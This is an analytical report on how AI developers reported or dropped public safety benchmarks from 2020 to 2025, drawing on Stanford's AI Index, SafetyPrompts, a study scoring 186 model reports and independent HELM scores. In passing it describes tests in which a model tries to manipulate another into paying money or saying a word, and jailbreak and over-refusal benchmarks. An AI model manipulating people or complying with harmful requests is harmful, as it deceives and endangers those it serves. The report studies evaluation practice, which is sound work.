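Anthropic also published some of its own tests in full. In November 2025, the month it released Claude Opus 4.5, it measured political bias in six leading models and released the data so that competitors could check the results (Harvey, 2025, *Can AI Describe Your Politics Better Than You Can?*). The test still reflects Anthropic's own idea of even-handedness, but it included other companies' models and, unlike 100Q Hard, was open to outside examination.

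The scores in the table run from the first research paper to Claude 3. They do not show whether Anthropic kept or dropped any test for its main 2025 models, which were Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February), Claude 4 (May) and Claude Opus 4.5 (November). The Stanford count includes Claude Opus 4.5.

| Model and date | Test | Form in which Anthropic used it | Score (comparison model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research models, December 2021 | TruthfulQA | Multiple choice, MC1 | Chart only: largest models slightly better with distilled conversations |
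| | RealToxicityPrompts | Mean toxicity, 1,000 prompts, open-source detector | Chart only: lower with the 14 conversations |
| Research models, April 2022 | TruthfulQA | Multiple choice, MC1 | Chart only: larger models better after human feedback |
| | BBQ | BBQ-Lite; share of uses that are negative | Chart only: no clear bias in any model |
| Claude 2, July 2023 | BBQ | Comparison with the previous model | Better than Claude 1 |
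| Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | BBQ | Accuracy and bias score | Chart only: better than the Claude 2 models |
| | XSTest | Safe prompts only; share refused | 9% (Claude 2.1: 35.1%) |
| | WildChat | Refusals of toxic and non-toxic prompts | Chart only: far fewer refusals of harmless prompts than Claude 2 models |
| | TruthfulQA and RealToxicityPrompts | Missing from the card | No score |
| | 100Q Hard (company-built) | Share of correct answers | 46.5% (Claude 2.1: just over half as many) |
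| | Multi-factual (company-built) | Share of correct answers | 62.8% (Claude 2.1: 43.8%) |
| | Image and text red-teaming (company-built) | Share of harmless responses | 97.9% (Claude 3 Sonnet: 99.2%) |

Anthropic's online summary for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in 2026, describes the company's own honesty tests, including about 4,100 simulated sessions. It refers readers to the system card for details, so it does not show whether the 2026 cards still include any academic tests.

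## What independent counts of the reports found

Each of the four companies dropped some university safety tests between 2020 and 2025, though at different times and for different models. Three research projects have counted or scored the safety results of many developers, and all three found that developers report far less on safety than they could. The projects are less useful for tracking any one test, because none followed the same tests from GPT-3 to the end of 2025.

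### Stanford's AI Index tables

*Responsible AI* (Reuel, 2024), part of the 2024 edition of Stanford University's annual AI Index, compared which of five public tests developers had reported for their flagship models: TruthfulQA, RealToxicityPrompts, ToxiGen, BOLD and BBQ. It covered one model each from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and the French company Mistral. Three of the five developers had reported TruthfulQA, and no more than two had reported any one of the others. Mistral had reported none of the tests, although all five developers mentioned internal testing.

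Most of these entries match the companies' release documents. OpenAI reported TruthfulQA and RealToxicityPrompts for GPT-4, Meta reported TruthfulQA, ToxiGen and BOLD for Llama 2, and Google reported RealToxicityPrompts and, loosely, BBQ for Gemini 1.0. The remaining two entries are for Claude 2. One must be TruthfulQA, because three developers reported it and the other two were OpenAI and Meta. The other is presumably BBQ, on which Anthropic claimed an improvement when it released Claude 2. Anthropic therefore dropped TruthfulQA between Claude 2 and Claude 3.

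In the next edition, Reuel's *Responsible AI* (2025) examined seven models and kept only BBQ from the original five tests. It added HarmBench, Cybench, WMDP, StrongREJECT, the toxic conversations from WildChat, and three OpenAI tests, SimpleQA, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay. In MakeMePay, a model tries to manipulate another model into handing over money, and in MakeMeSay, into saying a particular word. The AI Index's *Responsible AI* (2026) applied the same nine tests to seven newer models.

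The table gives the number of tests each developer reported. The last two rows add up the entries and compare them with the Index's separate tables for general ability tests such as MMLU.

| Developer | 2024 edition (5 tests) | 2025 edition (9 tests) | 2026 edition (9 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4: 2 | o1: 6; GPT-4.5: 6 | GPT-5.2: 1 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0: 2 | Gemini 2.5: 1 | Gemini 3: 0 |
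| Meta | Llama 2: 3 | Llama 3.3: 0 | Llama 4 Maverick: 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2: 2 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 3 | Claude Opus 4.5: 3 |
| Mistral | Mistral 7B: 0 | Not included | Mistral 3 Large: 1 |
| DeepSeek | Not included | DeepSeek-R1: 1 | DeepSeek-V3.2: 0 |
| xAI | Not included | Grok-2: 0 | Grok 4.1: 0 |
| Share of possible safety entries, calculated | 9 of 25 (36%) | 17 of 63 (27%) | 5 of 63 (8%) |
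| Share of possible general-ability entries, calculated | 35 of 45 (78%) | 34 of 42 (81%) | 36 of 63 (57%) |

In every edition of the Index, developers reported general ability much more consistently than safety. The share of general ability results that developers reported fell in 2026, partly because xAI reported none for Grok 4.1 and partly because the Index had added newer tests that few developers had adopted. The share for safety fell much further, although the list of safety tests had not changed.

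OpenAI accounts for nearly all of the fall from 17 safety entries to five. The 2025 edition included two of its models, with six entries each, and the 2026 edition included one, with a single entry. The other developers together went from five entries to four. Between those two editions, OpenAI stopped reporting most of the listed tests, after reporting far more of them than any other developer. Most of the others had reported few to begin with, so the tables don't show a general decline in reporting.

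The fall in OpenAI's number of entries also depends on which model the Index chose. It chose GPT-5.2, which came with an update to an earlier system card. For GPT-5, released four months before, OpenAI had published results on BBQ, SimpleQA and its adapted StrongREJECT. If the Index had chosen GPT-5, OpenAI would have had at least three entries, as many as Anthropic but half as many as o1 had.

Timing also affects Google's count. Reuel described the models in the 2025 edition as released in 2024, but GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 came out in early 2025. The edition appeared that April, so its single entry for Gemini 2.5 could not have reflected the full report that Google published in June, which included a chart of results on questions from WMDP. Meta's zeros are more robust, since its long report on Llama 3 also left out the public tests it had used for Llama 2.

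The AI Index's 2026 table of safety tests that developers report has fewer than a third as many entries as the previous year's. The Index nevertheless wrote that benchmarking for responsible AI was increasing but not keeping up with the technology. That could be true of the number of safety tests researchers publish, which has grown, but it is not true of the listed tests that developers report.

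### What the tables leave out

The list of tests changed after the first edition, so the later tables can't show whether developers stopped reporting TruthfulQA, RealToxicityPrompts, ToxiGen or BOLD. Readers can trace only BBQ across all three tables.

Reuel wrote in 2025 that the tests TruthfulQA and HaluEval had "struggled to gain traction". This is hard to reconcile with the previous edition, in which more developers had reported TruthfulQA than any other test. It was also the test mentioned in the most research papers in 2023, with 369, compared with 319 for RealToxicityPrompts and 75 for BBQ. Meta and Anthropic had abandoned TruthfulQA by 2025, but that is different from never having adopted it.

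The new list also favoured OpenAI, because a company is likely to report its own tests. OpenAI had written three of the nine, and Anthropic had written none. The six entries each for o1 and GPT-4.5 are probably those three plus BBQ, StrongREJECT and WildChat, which OpenAI used for its models around that time. If so, removing OpenAI's own tests would leave three entries for each model, no more than Anthropic had for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

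The list omits XSTest, even though both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported it. It also omits the tests that Meta and Anthropic wrote and published, such as Meta's CyberSecEval series. Including one company's tests but not the others' makes that company look more open than it is.

An entry in the tables also doesn't show how the developer ran the test. In the 2024 table, GPT-4 and Llama 2 both have an entry for TruthfulQA, but GPT-4's score comes from multiple-choice questions and Llama 2's from free answers. The BBQ entry for Gemini 1.0 comes from a single remark that gives a rounded figure.

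GPT-5.2's only entry shows most clearly how the count depends on the treatment of adapted tests. AI Index researchers counted it as StrongREJECT and noted that no other developer in the 2026 table had reported the test. But OpenAI had used its own adapted version, so the same mark covers o1's result on the public benchmark and GPT-5.2's result on a mostly private one. If adapted tests were excluded, GPT-5.2 would have no entries. Under a looser rule, Gemini 3 would gain one for SimpleQA Verified, which Google derived from a test on the list.

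The main finding still holds, because the total for 2026 is very low under either rule. The researchers wrote that developers do carry out internal evaluations but rarely disclose them in a form that outsiders can compare, and the tables support that claim better than they support a ranking of companies. The researchers did not claim that the total measured how much testing developers do.

### A review of 29 releases in 2024

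*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 public datasets for evaluating or improving the safety of language models and checked which of them developers used. Paul Röttger had also led the work on XSTest, so he had some interest in developers adopting public tests. The team published its data and code, so others can check the count.

The researchers took the top 50 entries on Chatbot Arena as of 25 July 2024. The leaderboard ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. Several entries were versions of the same model, so the 50 came down to 29 releases, all from companies. The researchers looked for safety results in each release's technical report, launch post or model card.

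| Safety results in the release documents | Number of releases |
|---|---|
| On public datasets only | 5 (calculated) |
| On both public datasets and private data | 8 (calculated) |
| On private data only | 3 |
| None | 13 |

Sixteen of the 29 developers' documents contained at least one safety score. Thirteen of those 16 used at least one public dataset, and 11 used undisclosed data. The three that used only undisclosed data were Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen 2 and Microsoft's Phi 3. Private testing was common by mid-2024, but most developers that published safety results still used public datasets.

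One of the 13 releases without any results was GPT-4o, then at the top of the leaderboard. OpenAI's launch post mentioned safety measures but gave no scores. The system card, which included a TruthfulQA score, came out two weeks after the cut-off date. Counting it would raise the number of releases with safety results to 17 and the number with results on a public dataset to 14. A count with a cut-off date fairly reflects what GPT-4o's users could read during its first months, but it can make a late report look like a missing one.

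The most popular datasets were old and few in number:

| Dataset | Releases that reported it |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 8 |
| BBQ | 6 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 3 |
| ToxiGen | 3 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 3 |

Developers used only 14 of the public safety datasets across all 29 releases, and they used six of those only once. Google used seven of the 14 for Gemma 2 alone.

TruthfulQA was in half of the releases with any safety results, which made it the closest thing to a standard safety test in the summer of 2024. Still, only 8 of the 29 releases reported it, whereas MMLU was used almost universally. Röttger and colleagues also observed that developers often presented TruthfulQA as a test of ability, so a reader who looked only at the safety sections of the documents could have missed many of these scores.

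The counts also depend on the definition of safety. The researchers included TruthfulQA but excluded most tests of factual accuracy. A developer that replaced TruthfulQA with SimpleQA would therefore appear to have dropped a safety test, but it would gain an entry under Stanford's later list.

The same study also examined nine popular collections of tests, such as Stanford's HELM and BIG-bench, from evaluators with no model to sell. Together the collections used 26 public safety datasets, 17 of which appeared in only one collection. TruthfulQA was again the most popular, appearing in four of the nine. Because these evaluators agreed on which tests to use no more than developers did, the variety among release documents is, on its own, weak evidence of selective reporting. The comparison does not cover cases where a developer drops a test on which its newest model did badly.

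### Scoring the detail of 186 reports

The largest study, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), examined 186 reports that developers published with their models from 2018 to the third quarter of 2025. The team scored each report on seven subjects rather than on named tests. The subjects were bias, sensitive content (such as hate speech), unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

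Each score runs from 0 to 3:

- *0* means that the report contains no evaluation of the subject.
- *1* means a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for the problem.
- *2* means a concrete result with little explanation of the method, such as a percentage on a named benchmark.
- *3* means enough detail for a reader to understand the result and put it in context.

The researchers adjusted the criteria for environmental and financial cost, where a report might list hardware instead of a test score. One person usually scored each item, but two people independently scored a sample of 390 items, and a lead author settled disagreements.

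Of the 186 reports, 125 (67%) had no evaluation for bias and 93 (50%) had none for sensitive content. The four companies' averages were well above those of most developers, but they differed by subject.

| Developer | Reports | Bias | Sensitive content | All seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 15 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.30 |
| Meta | 8 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.18 |
| OpenAI | 17 | 1.47 | 1.29 | 0.74 |
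| Anthropic | 9 | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0.51 |

This order is almost the reverse of the one in the AI Index's last two tables, where OpenAI and Anthropic had more entries than Google and Meta. The two projects measured different things. Reuel and colleagues averaged over many years and models, so Meta's detailed early papers count as much as the sparse model card for Llama 4. They also gave credit for private tests if the developer described them well. Meta's score of 2.75 for reporting environmental cost raised its overall average a lot.

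The researchers concluded that developers' reporting on bias had declined, but the trend in quarterly averages since 2023 is more complicated. The last column is the average multiplied by the number of models.

| Quarter | Models | Average bias score | Total of all scores, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, first | 4 | 1.50 | 6 |
| 2023, second | 11 | 0.55 | 6 |
| 2023, third | 12 | 1.00 | 12 |
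| 2023, fourth | 11 | 0.82 | 9 |
| 2024, first | 18 | 0.94 | 17 |
| 2024, second | 15 | 0.87 | 13 |
| 2024, third | 22 | 0.23 | 5 |
| 2024, fourth | 19 | 0.42 | 8 |
| 2025, first | 14 | 0.57 | 8 |
| 2025, second | 22 | 0.32 | 7 |
| 2025, third | 11 | 1.09 | 12 |

Pooling the quarters gives averages of 0.87 for 2023, 0.58 for 2024 and 0.57 for the first three quarters of 2025. The quarterly average fell in mid-2024 and stayed low for a year. In the third quarter of 2025 it more than tripled, from 0.32 to 1.09, its highest level since early 2023.

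With only 11 models in that quarter, a few reports could produce most of the rise. If two reports that scored 3 had scored 0 instead, the average would have been 0.55. The quarter includes GPT-5, for which OpenAI reported BBQ results. The average scores for sensitive content and privacy also rose, from 0.55 to 1.36 and from zero to 0.64. These simultaneous rises are stronger evidence that the quarter had a larger share of releases from developers that write long safety documents than that developers in general had become more interested in bias.

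The same problem affects the earlier fall. The average for a quarter depends on which developers released models in it. Alibaba scored zero on bias for all ten of its models, and Stability AI scored zero for all eight of its models. A quarter with many releases from such developers would have a low average even if every company reported as much as before.

Comparing each developer with its own earlier reports avoids this problem. Reuel and colleagues found that Meta reported on bias in detail for OPT, LLaMA and Llama 2 but only vaguely for its latest release, and that reporting declined similarly at Google and Anthropic. These declines are the study's strongest evidence that reporting on bias got worse, and Meta's release documents show the same pattern. Anthropic's decline is compatible with its steady three entries in the AI Index, because a company can report the same number of tests in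 less detail.

The study ends too early to capture OpenAI's decline. The team collected reports between July and October 2025, before Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 came out and before OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December. So the rise in the third quarter doesn't contradict the low totals in Stanford's 2026 table, which mostly describe models from the last two months of the year.

Reuel and colleagues also examined 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them third-party studies and leaderboards. Third-party evaluations scored 2.64 on average, and developers' own scored 0.77. Part of this gap arises because the researchers scored each developer's report on all seven subjects, with zeros for those it ignored, but scored outside studies only on the subjects they examined. So an outside study could hardly score zero. A fairer comparison would include only the developers' reports that discussed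 the subject.

The outside work is nonetheless substantial, with 465 evaluations of bias and 1,388 of sensitive content, counted model by model. According to the AI Index, the best-known public evaluators, such as Epoch and Artificial Analysis, contribute little to this because they focus on abilities such as reasoning and coding. Much of the safety evidence is therefore scattered across research papers, where a customer choosing between models is unlikely to look.

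The scale also measures only how fully a developer explains a result, not whether the evaluation was sound. A well-described private test can score 3 even though no outsider can repeat it, while a BBQ score reported without explanation earns a 2. None of the seven subjects covers truthfulness, over-refusal or dangerous knowledge, so the study also can't show the disappearance of TruthfulQA or XSTest.

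The three projects are also not fully independent of one another. Anka Reuel wrote the AI Index chapters of 2024 and 2025 and was a lead author of the larger study. Some of her co-authors had contributed to models or evaluations in the sample. The team disclosed this and applied the same procedure to the whole sample.

To find out why reporting varied, the team interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers in September 2025, for 45 to 90 minutes each. All had direct experience developing, evaluating or governing models. The researchers acknowledged that the group was small and that few people outside Europe and North America had responded. The interviews can suggest reasons for leaving out results, but not how common each reason is.

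## Why tests were dropped or replaced

Developers seldom explain why a test is missing from a release document. Google did cite saturation for its bias tests, and Meta set out its doubts about public tests a year before it stopped using them. Five explanations each fit part of the record, but they imply different patterns in which tests disappear and from whose documents.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
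|---|---|
| Saturation | Independent scores bunch near the maximum, and companies omit the test whether they rank first or last on it |
| Poor fit with chat models | Tests that ask a model to continue a text disappear, while tests made of questions or requests survive |
| A better private test | A company-built result on the same subject appears in the same document, with enough detail to interpret it |
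| A bad score | Companies that do badly on a test omit it, and companies that do well print it |
| Lost priority | Public and private results on a subject disappear together, whatever the scores |

A company may omit a test for more than one reason. For example, it might stop running a test that is saturated and covers a subject the company has lost interest in.

### Independent scores

To judge whether a company had something to hide, a reader needs scores that the company did not choose. In HELM Safety, Stanford researchers run the same five tests on models from many companies. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, collected the results on 3 November 2025.

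| Test | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick | Grok 4 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, accuracy | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| XSTest | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| HarmBench | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
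| Average of the five | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Average without HarmBench, calculated | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all scored at least 0.93 on every test except HarmBench, and the best and worst scores on each of those tests were at most 0.06 apart, which is consistent with saturation. A customer choosing between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would learn little from their XSTest scores of 0.96 and 0.99.

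The BBQ and XSTest scores are evidence against the idea that companies left these tests out to hide bad results. In Stanford's run, GPT-5 scored 0.97 on BBQ and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.96, yet OpenAI reported BBQ and Google omitted it from its safety results. Google also relied on private tests to measure unnecessary refusals, although its model had the best XSTest score of the six.

Saturation only partly explains the omissions. Llama 4 Maverick still got 7% of the BBQ questions wrong, compared with 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show whether the wrong answers followed stereotypes. BBQ scores also still differed between OpenAI's own models in January 2025, so saturation explains omissions in late 2025 better than earlier ones.

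Companies also kept reporting high scores on tests of general ability. In late 2025, OpenAI and Google still reported versions of MMLU for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Reporting a saturated score takes one line and reassures readers that the new model hasn't got worse. If saturation were the only reason for dropping safety tests, companies should have dropped MMLU too.

### HarmBench and the charge of hiding bad scores

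HarmBench was far from saturated. If its score is the share of harmful requests that a model handles safely, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 35% of them and GPT-5 on 2%. HarmBench also accounts for nearly all the difference between the four companies' averages. Without it, Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini would each average 0.98.

Google and Meta therefore had a motive to leave HarmBench out. Stanford's AI Index, which includes HarmBench among its nine safety tests, found none of them in the documents for Gemini 3 and Llama 4 Maverick. But OpenAI, whose model had the best score, also left HarmBench out. The only jailbreak results in the main safety section of the GPT-5 card come from OpenAI's adapted version of StrongREJECT, and StrongREJECT is the only test the Index lists for GPT-5.2. It is less clear whether Anthropic left HarmBench out, because the Index lists three of the nine tests for Claude Opus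 4.5 and HarmBench could be one of them.

OpenAI did not publish its HarmBench score of 0.98, a good result. This weakens the case that Google and Meta left out HarmBench to hide poor scores, but doesn't rule it out, since companies can omit the same test for different reasons. OpenAI reported results from its adapted version of StrongREJECT instead, while Meta's model card for Llama 4 had no safety scores.

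Google did publish the high success rate of its own automated attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which pointed to the same weakness. A company determined to hide that weakness would probably have withheld this figure too. But the test was private, so readers could not see from the figure that some rivals were doing much better.

HarmBench may also be a test that Google and Meta never adopted, rather than one they dropped. It dates from 2024, and there is no known score on it in either company's documents for an earlier flagship model.

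The HELM scores are imperfect evidence of what the companies knew. Google and Meta published their documents for these two models months before the Institute collected the scores, and the companies' own runs may have given different results. Anthropic also complained in 2023 that HELM did not use the conversation format from Claude's training.

Earlier releases give more support to the charge that companies dropped tests to hide weaknesses. After InstructGPT, OpenAI dropped the bias tests on which human feedback had not helped, and after Llama 2, Meta dropped TruthfulQA, on which it had trailed ChatGPT. However, both companies had published these poor results themselves, and OpenAI reported several regressions in 2025. This makes concealment a less likely motive, though the companies may have been reluctant to publish poor results a second time.

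### Tests that no longer suited chatbots

RealToxicityPrompts, CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet and BOLD date from when language models mainly continued text. A chatbot given half a sentence may instead ask what the user wants, and its customers care more about how it handles requests than how it continues text.

The dates when these tests disappeared mostly fit this explanation. OpenAI last reported RealToxicityPrompts results for GPT-4, Meta for the first LLaMA, and Google's Gemini team for Gemini 1.0. Anthropic used the test in its early research but not in the Claude 3 model card. The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic adopted in 2024, including XSTest and WildChat, consist of requests to a chatbot.

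Google's Gemma 2 is an exception. Google ran RealToxicityPrompts and CrowS-Pairs on the versions it had trained to follow instructions, so developers could still use the older tests on chat models, even if the awkward fit gave them a reason to prefer others.

TruthfulQA may not measure safety at all, which is a stronger objection to it than poor fit or saturation. The test consists of ordinary questions, so poor fit can't explain why the companies dropped it. It also wasn't saturated at the time, since the last scores that OpenAI and Meta published were still well short of the maximum.

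### Safety tests that track general ability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether safety scores rise simply because models become more capable. The title refers to presenting gains in general ability as progress on safety. If a larger model does better on a "safety" test for the same reason that it does better on MMLU, the score is a poor measure of the developer's work on safety.

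They began by building a single measure of ability. They collected scores on 12 general benchmarks, including MMLU and tests of mathematics and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark so that its scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. A model's ability score is its result on that combination:

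ability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

Here B is the table of rescaled scores, with one row per model, and PC₁ is the list of weights. Among the 26 chat models in the study, this single score accounted for 70.8% of the variation across all the benchmarks. The scores ranged from −7.56 for a tiny model from Alibaba's Qwen family to 4.85 for Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B.

Ren and colleagues next computed the Spearman correlation between ability and each safety score, which compares how the models rank on the two measures. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on ability and 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5 on a safety test, the squared differences in rank add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9, or 90%. They repeated the calculation with the amount of computing used in training in place of ability, which they could obtain or estimate for 21 of the chat models. For comparison, the general benchmarks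 had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the researchers treated anything below 40% as low.

The table gives their results for tests that also appear in the companies' release documents or in Stanford's counts. They reversed some scales so that a higher score always means a safer model.

| Test | Correlation with ability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 81.2% | 83.1% |
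| BBQ, disambiguated | 76.8% | – |
| Winogender | 75.6% | – |
| CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| BBQ, ambiguous | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| HarmBench requests, three kinds of jailbreak | −28.4% to −42.8% | −9.2% to −22.5% |
| WMDP, three subjects | −81.1% to −87.5% | −83.0% to −91.1% |

TruthfulQA scores correlate more strongly with general ability than scores on general benchmarks correlate with one another on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that, for chat models, TruthfulQA seemed to be just another measure of accuracy. They found a similar problem in about half of the safety benchmarks they examined.

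This gives developers a respectable reason to drop TruthfulQA, although none of the four companies has publicly given it. It also counts against the explanation that companies dropped tests because of bad scores. A company that wanted to look safe without doing much would keep TruthfulQA, Winogender and the disambiguated half of BBQ, where scores improve with model size. It would avoid jailbreak tests and BBQ's ambiguous questions, on which more capable models tended to do somewhat worse. Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI did nearly the opposite, dropping Winogender and TruthfulQA and adopting StrongREJECT and both halves of BBQ.

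The criticism also applies to the companies' replacements for TruthfulQA. Ren and colleagues noted that ordinary accuracy at answering questions already tracks general ability, and SimpleQA measures that accuracy. Google appropriately included SimpleQA Verified in its table of general ability for Gemini 3 Pro.

*Safetywashing* also criticises Google DeepMind for presenting higher accuracy on disambiguated BBQ questions as a safety result. The criticism is right if a developer advertises that accuracy as a gain in fairness. But developers should still publish it, because a model can get a low bias score by declining to answer, as Anthropic found with its own models, and readers can't tell whether this has happened without the accuracy figure.

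The study has several weaknesses. A correlation across many models doesn't show why a particular model improved. InstructGPT, for example, did far better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3, a model of the same size. The sample also ranged from very small to fairly large models, which tends to raise correlations. TruthfulQA scores might track ability less closely among the best models of late 2025. Most of the researchers also worked at the Center for AI Safety, which helped write HarmBench and WMDP, two of the tests that did well in the study.

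Later work partly supports the distinction between knowledge and behaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how inclined models are to act unsafely as agents with access to tools. Its safety scores correlated only weakly, at about 0.10, with the models' Chatbot Arena ratings.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, using MMLU and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, to measure knowledge. The results show that simple scores and small samples can mislead. On one benchmark, R-Judge, a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. Scores on R-Judge and another of the benchmarks, AgentHarm, had a strong negative correlation (−0.64) across seven models but almost none (+0.02) across 18.

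Across 19 models, AgentHarm scores had a correlation of 0.72 with scores on StrongREJECT requests under three jailbreaks, after adjustment for knowledge. Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. A company that swaps one refusal test for another may therefore lose less information than one that replaces TruthfulQA with SimpleQA or a bias test with a refusal test. The correlation would still need checking for any private test set, and only the set's owner can do that.

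### What the interviews reveal about motives

Reuel and colleagues provide the only direct testimony about why reporting on bias declined. A model designer at an unnamed for-profit company in the United States told them that the company considered bias "to a reasonable extent" but did not prioritize it. Citing the political climate, the interviewee added, "it's something we downplay".

That supports the lost-priority explanation, at least at one company. The same interviewee said that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic test intensively for sensitive content like hate speech. Another said that evaluations of sensitive content get more attention partly because such content is easier to define and measure. The companies' 2025 documents mostly report more results on harmful content than on bias.

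A second interviewee said that bias depends on context and that "there are no evals" for it. BBQ and several other bias tests do exist, so the interviewee may have meant that none of them captures the situations in which people use a model. The interviewee works at a university, so the remark is an outside expert's view, not evidence of what a developer was thinking.

In the clearest statement about avoiding embarrassment, an interviewee who develops evaluations at a for-profit company said that firms report nothing on environmental costs because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". The quotation should not be applied to bias or truthfulness, but it shows that someone in the industry considers avoiding embarrassment a normal reason for not reporting.

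Other interviewees gave commercial and staffing reasons. The one who spoke of downplaying bias said that companies often run evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator. A non-profit employee mentioned a lack of researchers. These reasons fit all five explanations to some degree, since a company short of time will first cut the tests that look saturated, unsuitable or unimportant.

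The interview evidence is thin. Only five of the ten interviewees worked for for-profit companies, and all five were anonymous, so no statement can establish what happened at any of the four developers. Interviewers were also supposed to show people charts of the reporting trends before asking what caused them, which encourages after-the-fact explanations. The most useful question in their guide was whether the organisation had run evaluations that it did not report, and if so, why. Interviewers could skip that part of the guide, and the paper quotes no direct answer to the question.

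A result missing from a model's release may also have been published later, as were 191 (13%) of the developers' own evaluations in the dataset. OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after the model's release.

### The case for private tests

The strongest argument for private tests is that a model can't have learned the answers. A model trained on text from the web may learn the questions and answers of a public test, which makes its score unreliable. OpenAI left BIG-bench out of its GPT-4 report for this reason. The risk grows the longer a test is public.

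Private prompts can also match real use more closely, as OpenAI intended with its Production Benchmarks, and a company can use them to test whether its model follows the company's own rules. Some secrecy is also sensible for safety. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) warns that publishing some details of tests for dangerous capabilities could help malicious users.

Keeping a test private does not make it independent of the model, since Google and OpenAI both trained models towards the standards their private tests apply. A company can overfit to its own test just as it can to a public one, and outsiders are less likely to notice. Google's separately run assurance evaluations reduce that risk, but the company published almost no numerical results from them.

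The main drawback of private tests is that nobody else can compare or check the results. This matters because evaluators often report different scores even on public tests. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compared 181 groups of results in which several organisations had reported the same measurement. In 94 of them, the scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold. With a private test there is no second score, so an error or a generous grader can go undetected.

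Companies could avoid most of this problem. A company can keep its prompts secret and still publish how many there are, a few examples, the grading method and the violation rate for each model. Meta did roughly this for Llama 2, but Google withheld the rates for Gemini 2.5, although publishing them would reveal nothing about the prompts. A company could also let an outside body run the secret prompts on rival models. The private-test explanation is most convincing when the new test covers the same subject as the old one and the company publishes these details. OpenAI's name-based fairness test for GPT-5.2 comes close to meeting both conditions, although it covers only gender. No company replaced TruthfulQA with a published test of whether its model repeats popular falsehoods.

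### Two proposals for fuller disclosure

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM as a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has a checklist that outsiders can use to grade a developer's report, and a three-page template for developers to fill in. The questions include:

- how many items the test has, and how the developer scored them;
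- which version of the model the developer tested, and with which safeguards switched on;
- how many times it ran the test, and how uncertain the result is;
- how people performed on the same test, or why that comparison would not make sense;
- what results would have changed the developer's conclusion, and whether it fixed them in advance.

When details are too sensitive to publish, STREAM suggests that developers share them with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. This would largely answer the objection that secret tests can't be checked.

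STREAM would expose many of the problems in the companies' documents if developers applied it to all safety tests. A figure like Google's −0.9% would fail because it is reported without the number of test items or the uncertainty. McCaslin and colleagues also criticise developers who alter academic tests without clearly explaining the changes, and use OpenAI's rewritten version of ProtocolQA to show why altered tests need good documentation. The first version of the standard covers only chemistry and biology, but they expect extending it to other areas, such as cybersecurity, to be relatively straightforward.

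The checklist would not reveal an omitted test, because no item requires a list of every test the developer ran. A company could run ten tests, publish the three with the best results and get full marks if it described those three well. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that selective disclosure happens. They cite companies that tested several variants of a model to do well on general benchmarks, or compared their models with rivals' outdated scores, and warn that the same could happen with safety tests.

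*Evaluation Cards* uses software to gather results from leaderboards, papers and companies, rather than asking developers to fill in a form. The software links each score to information about the test and the model. It also flags whether anyone could repeat the test from the published settings, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether other reported scores differ. The collection covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

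It found that at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers supplied none of these settings, while outsiders supplied 16.6% of them on average. For 98.2% of all pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score.

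*Evaluation Cards* could make some omissions easier to spot. Its page for a model might contain a HarmBench score from Stanford but none from the developer, or a BBQ score for one version but not the next. A reader would see that the developer had published no score, but not whether it had run the test, because the software can't collect unpublished scores.

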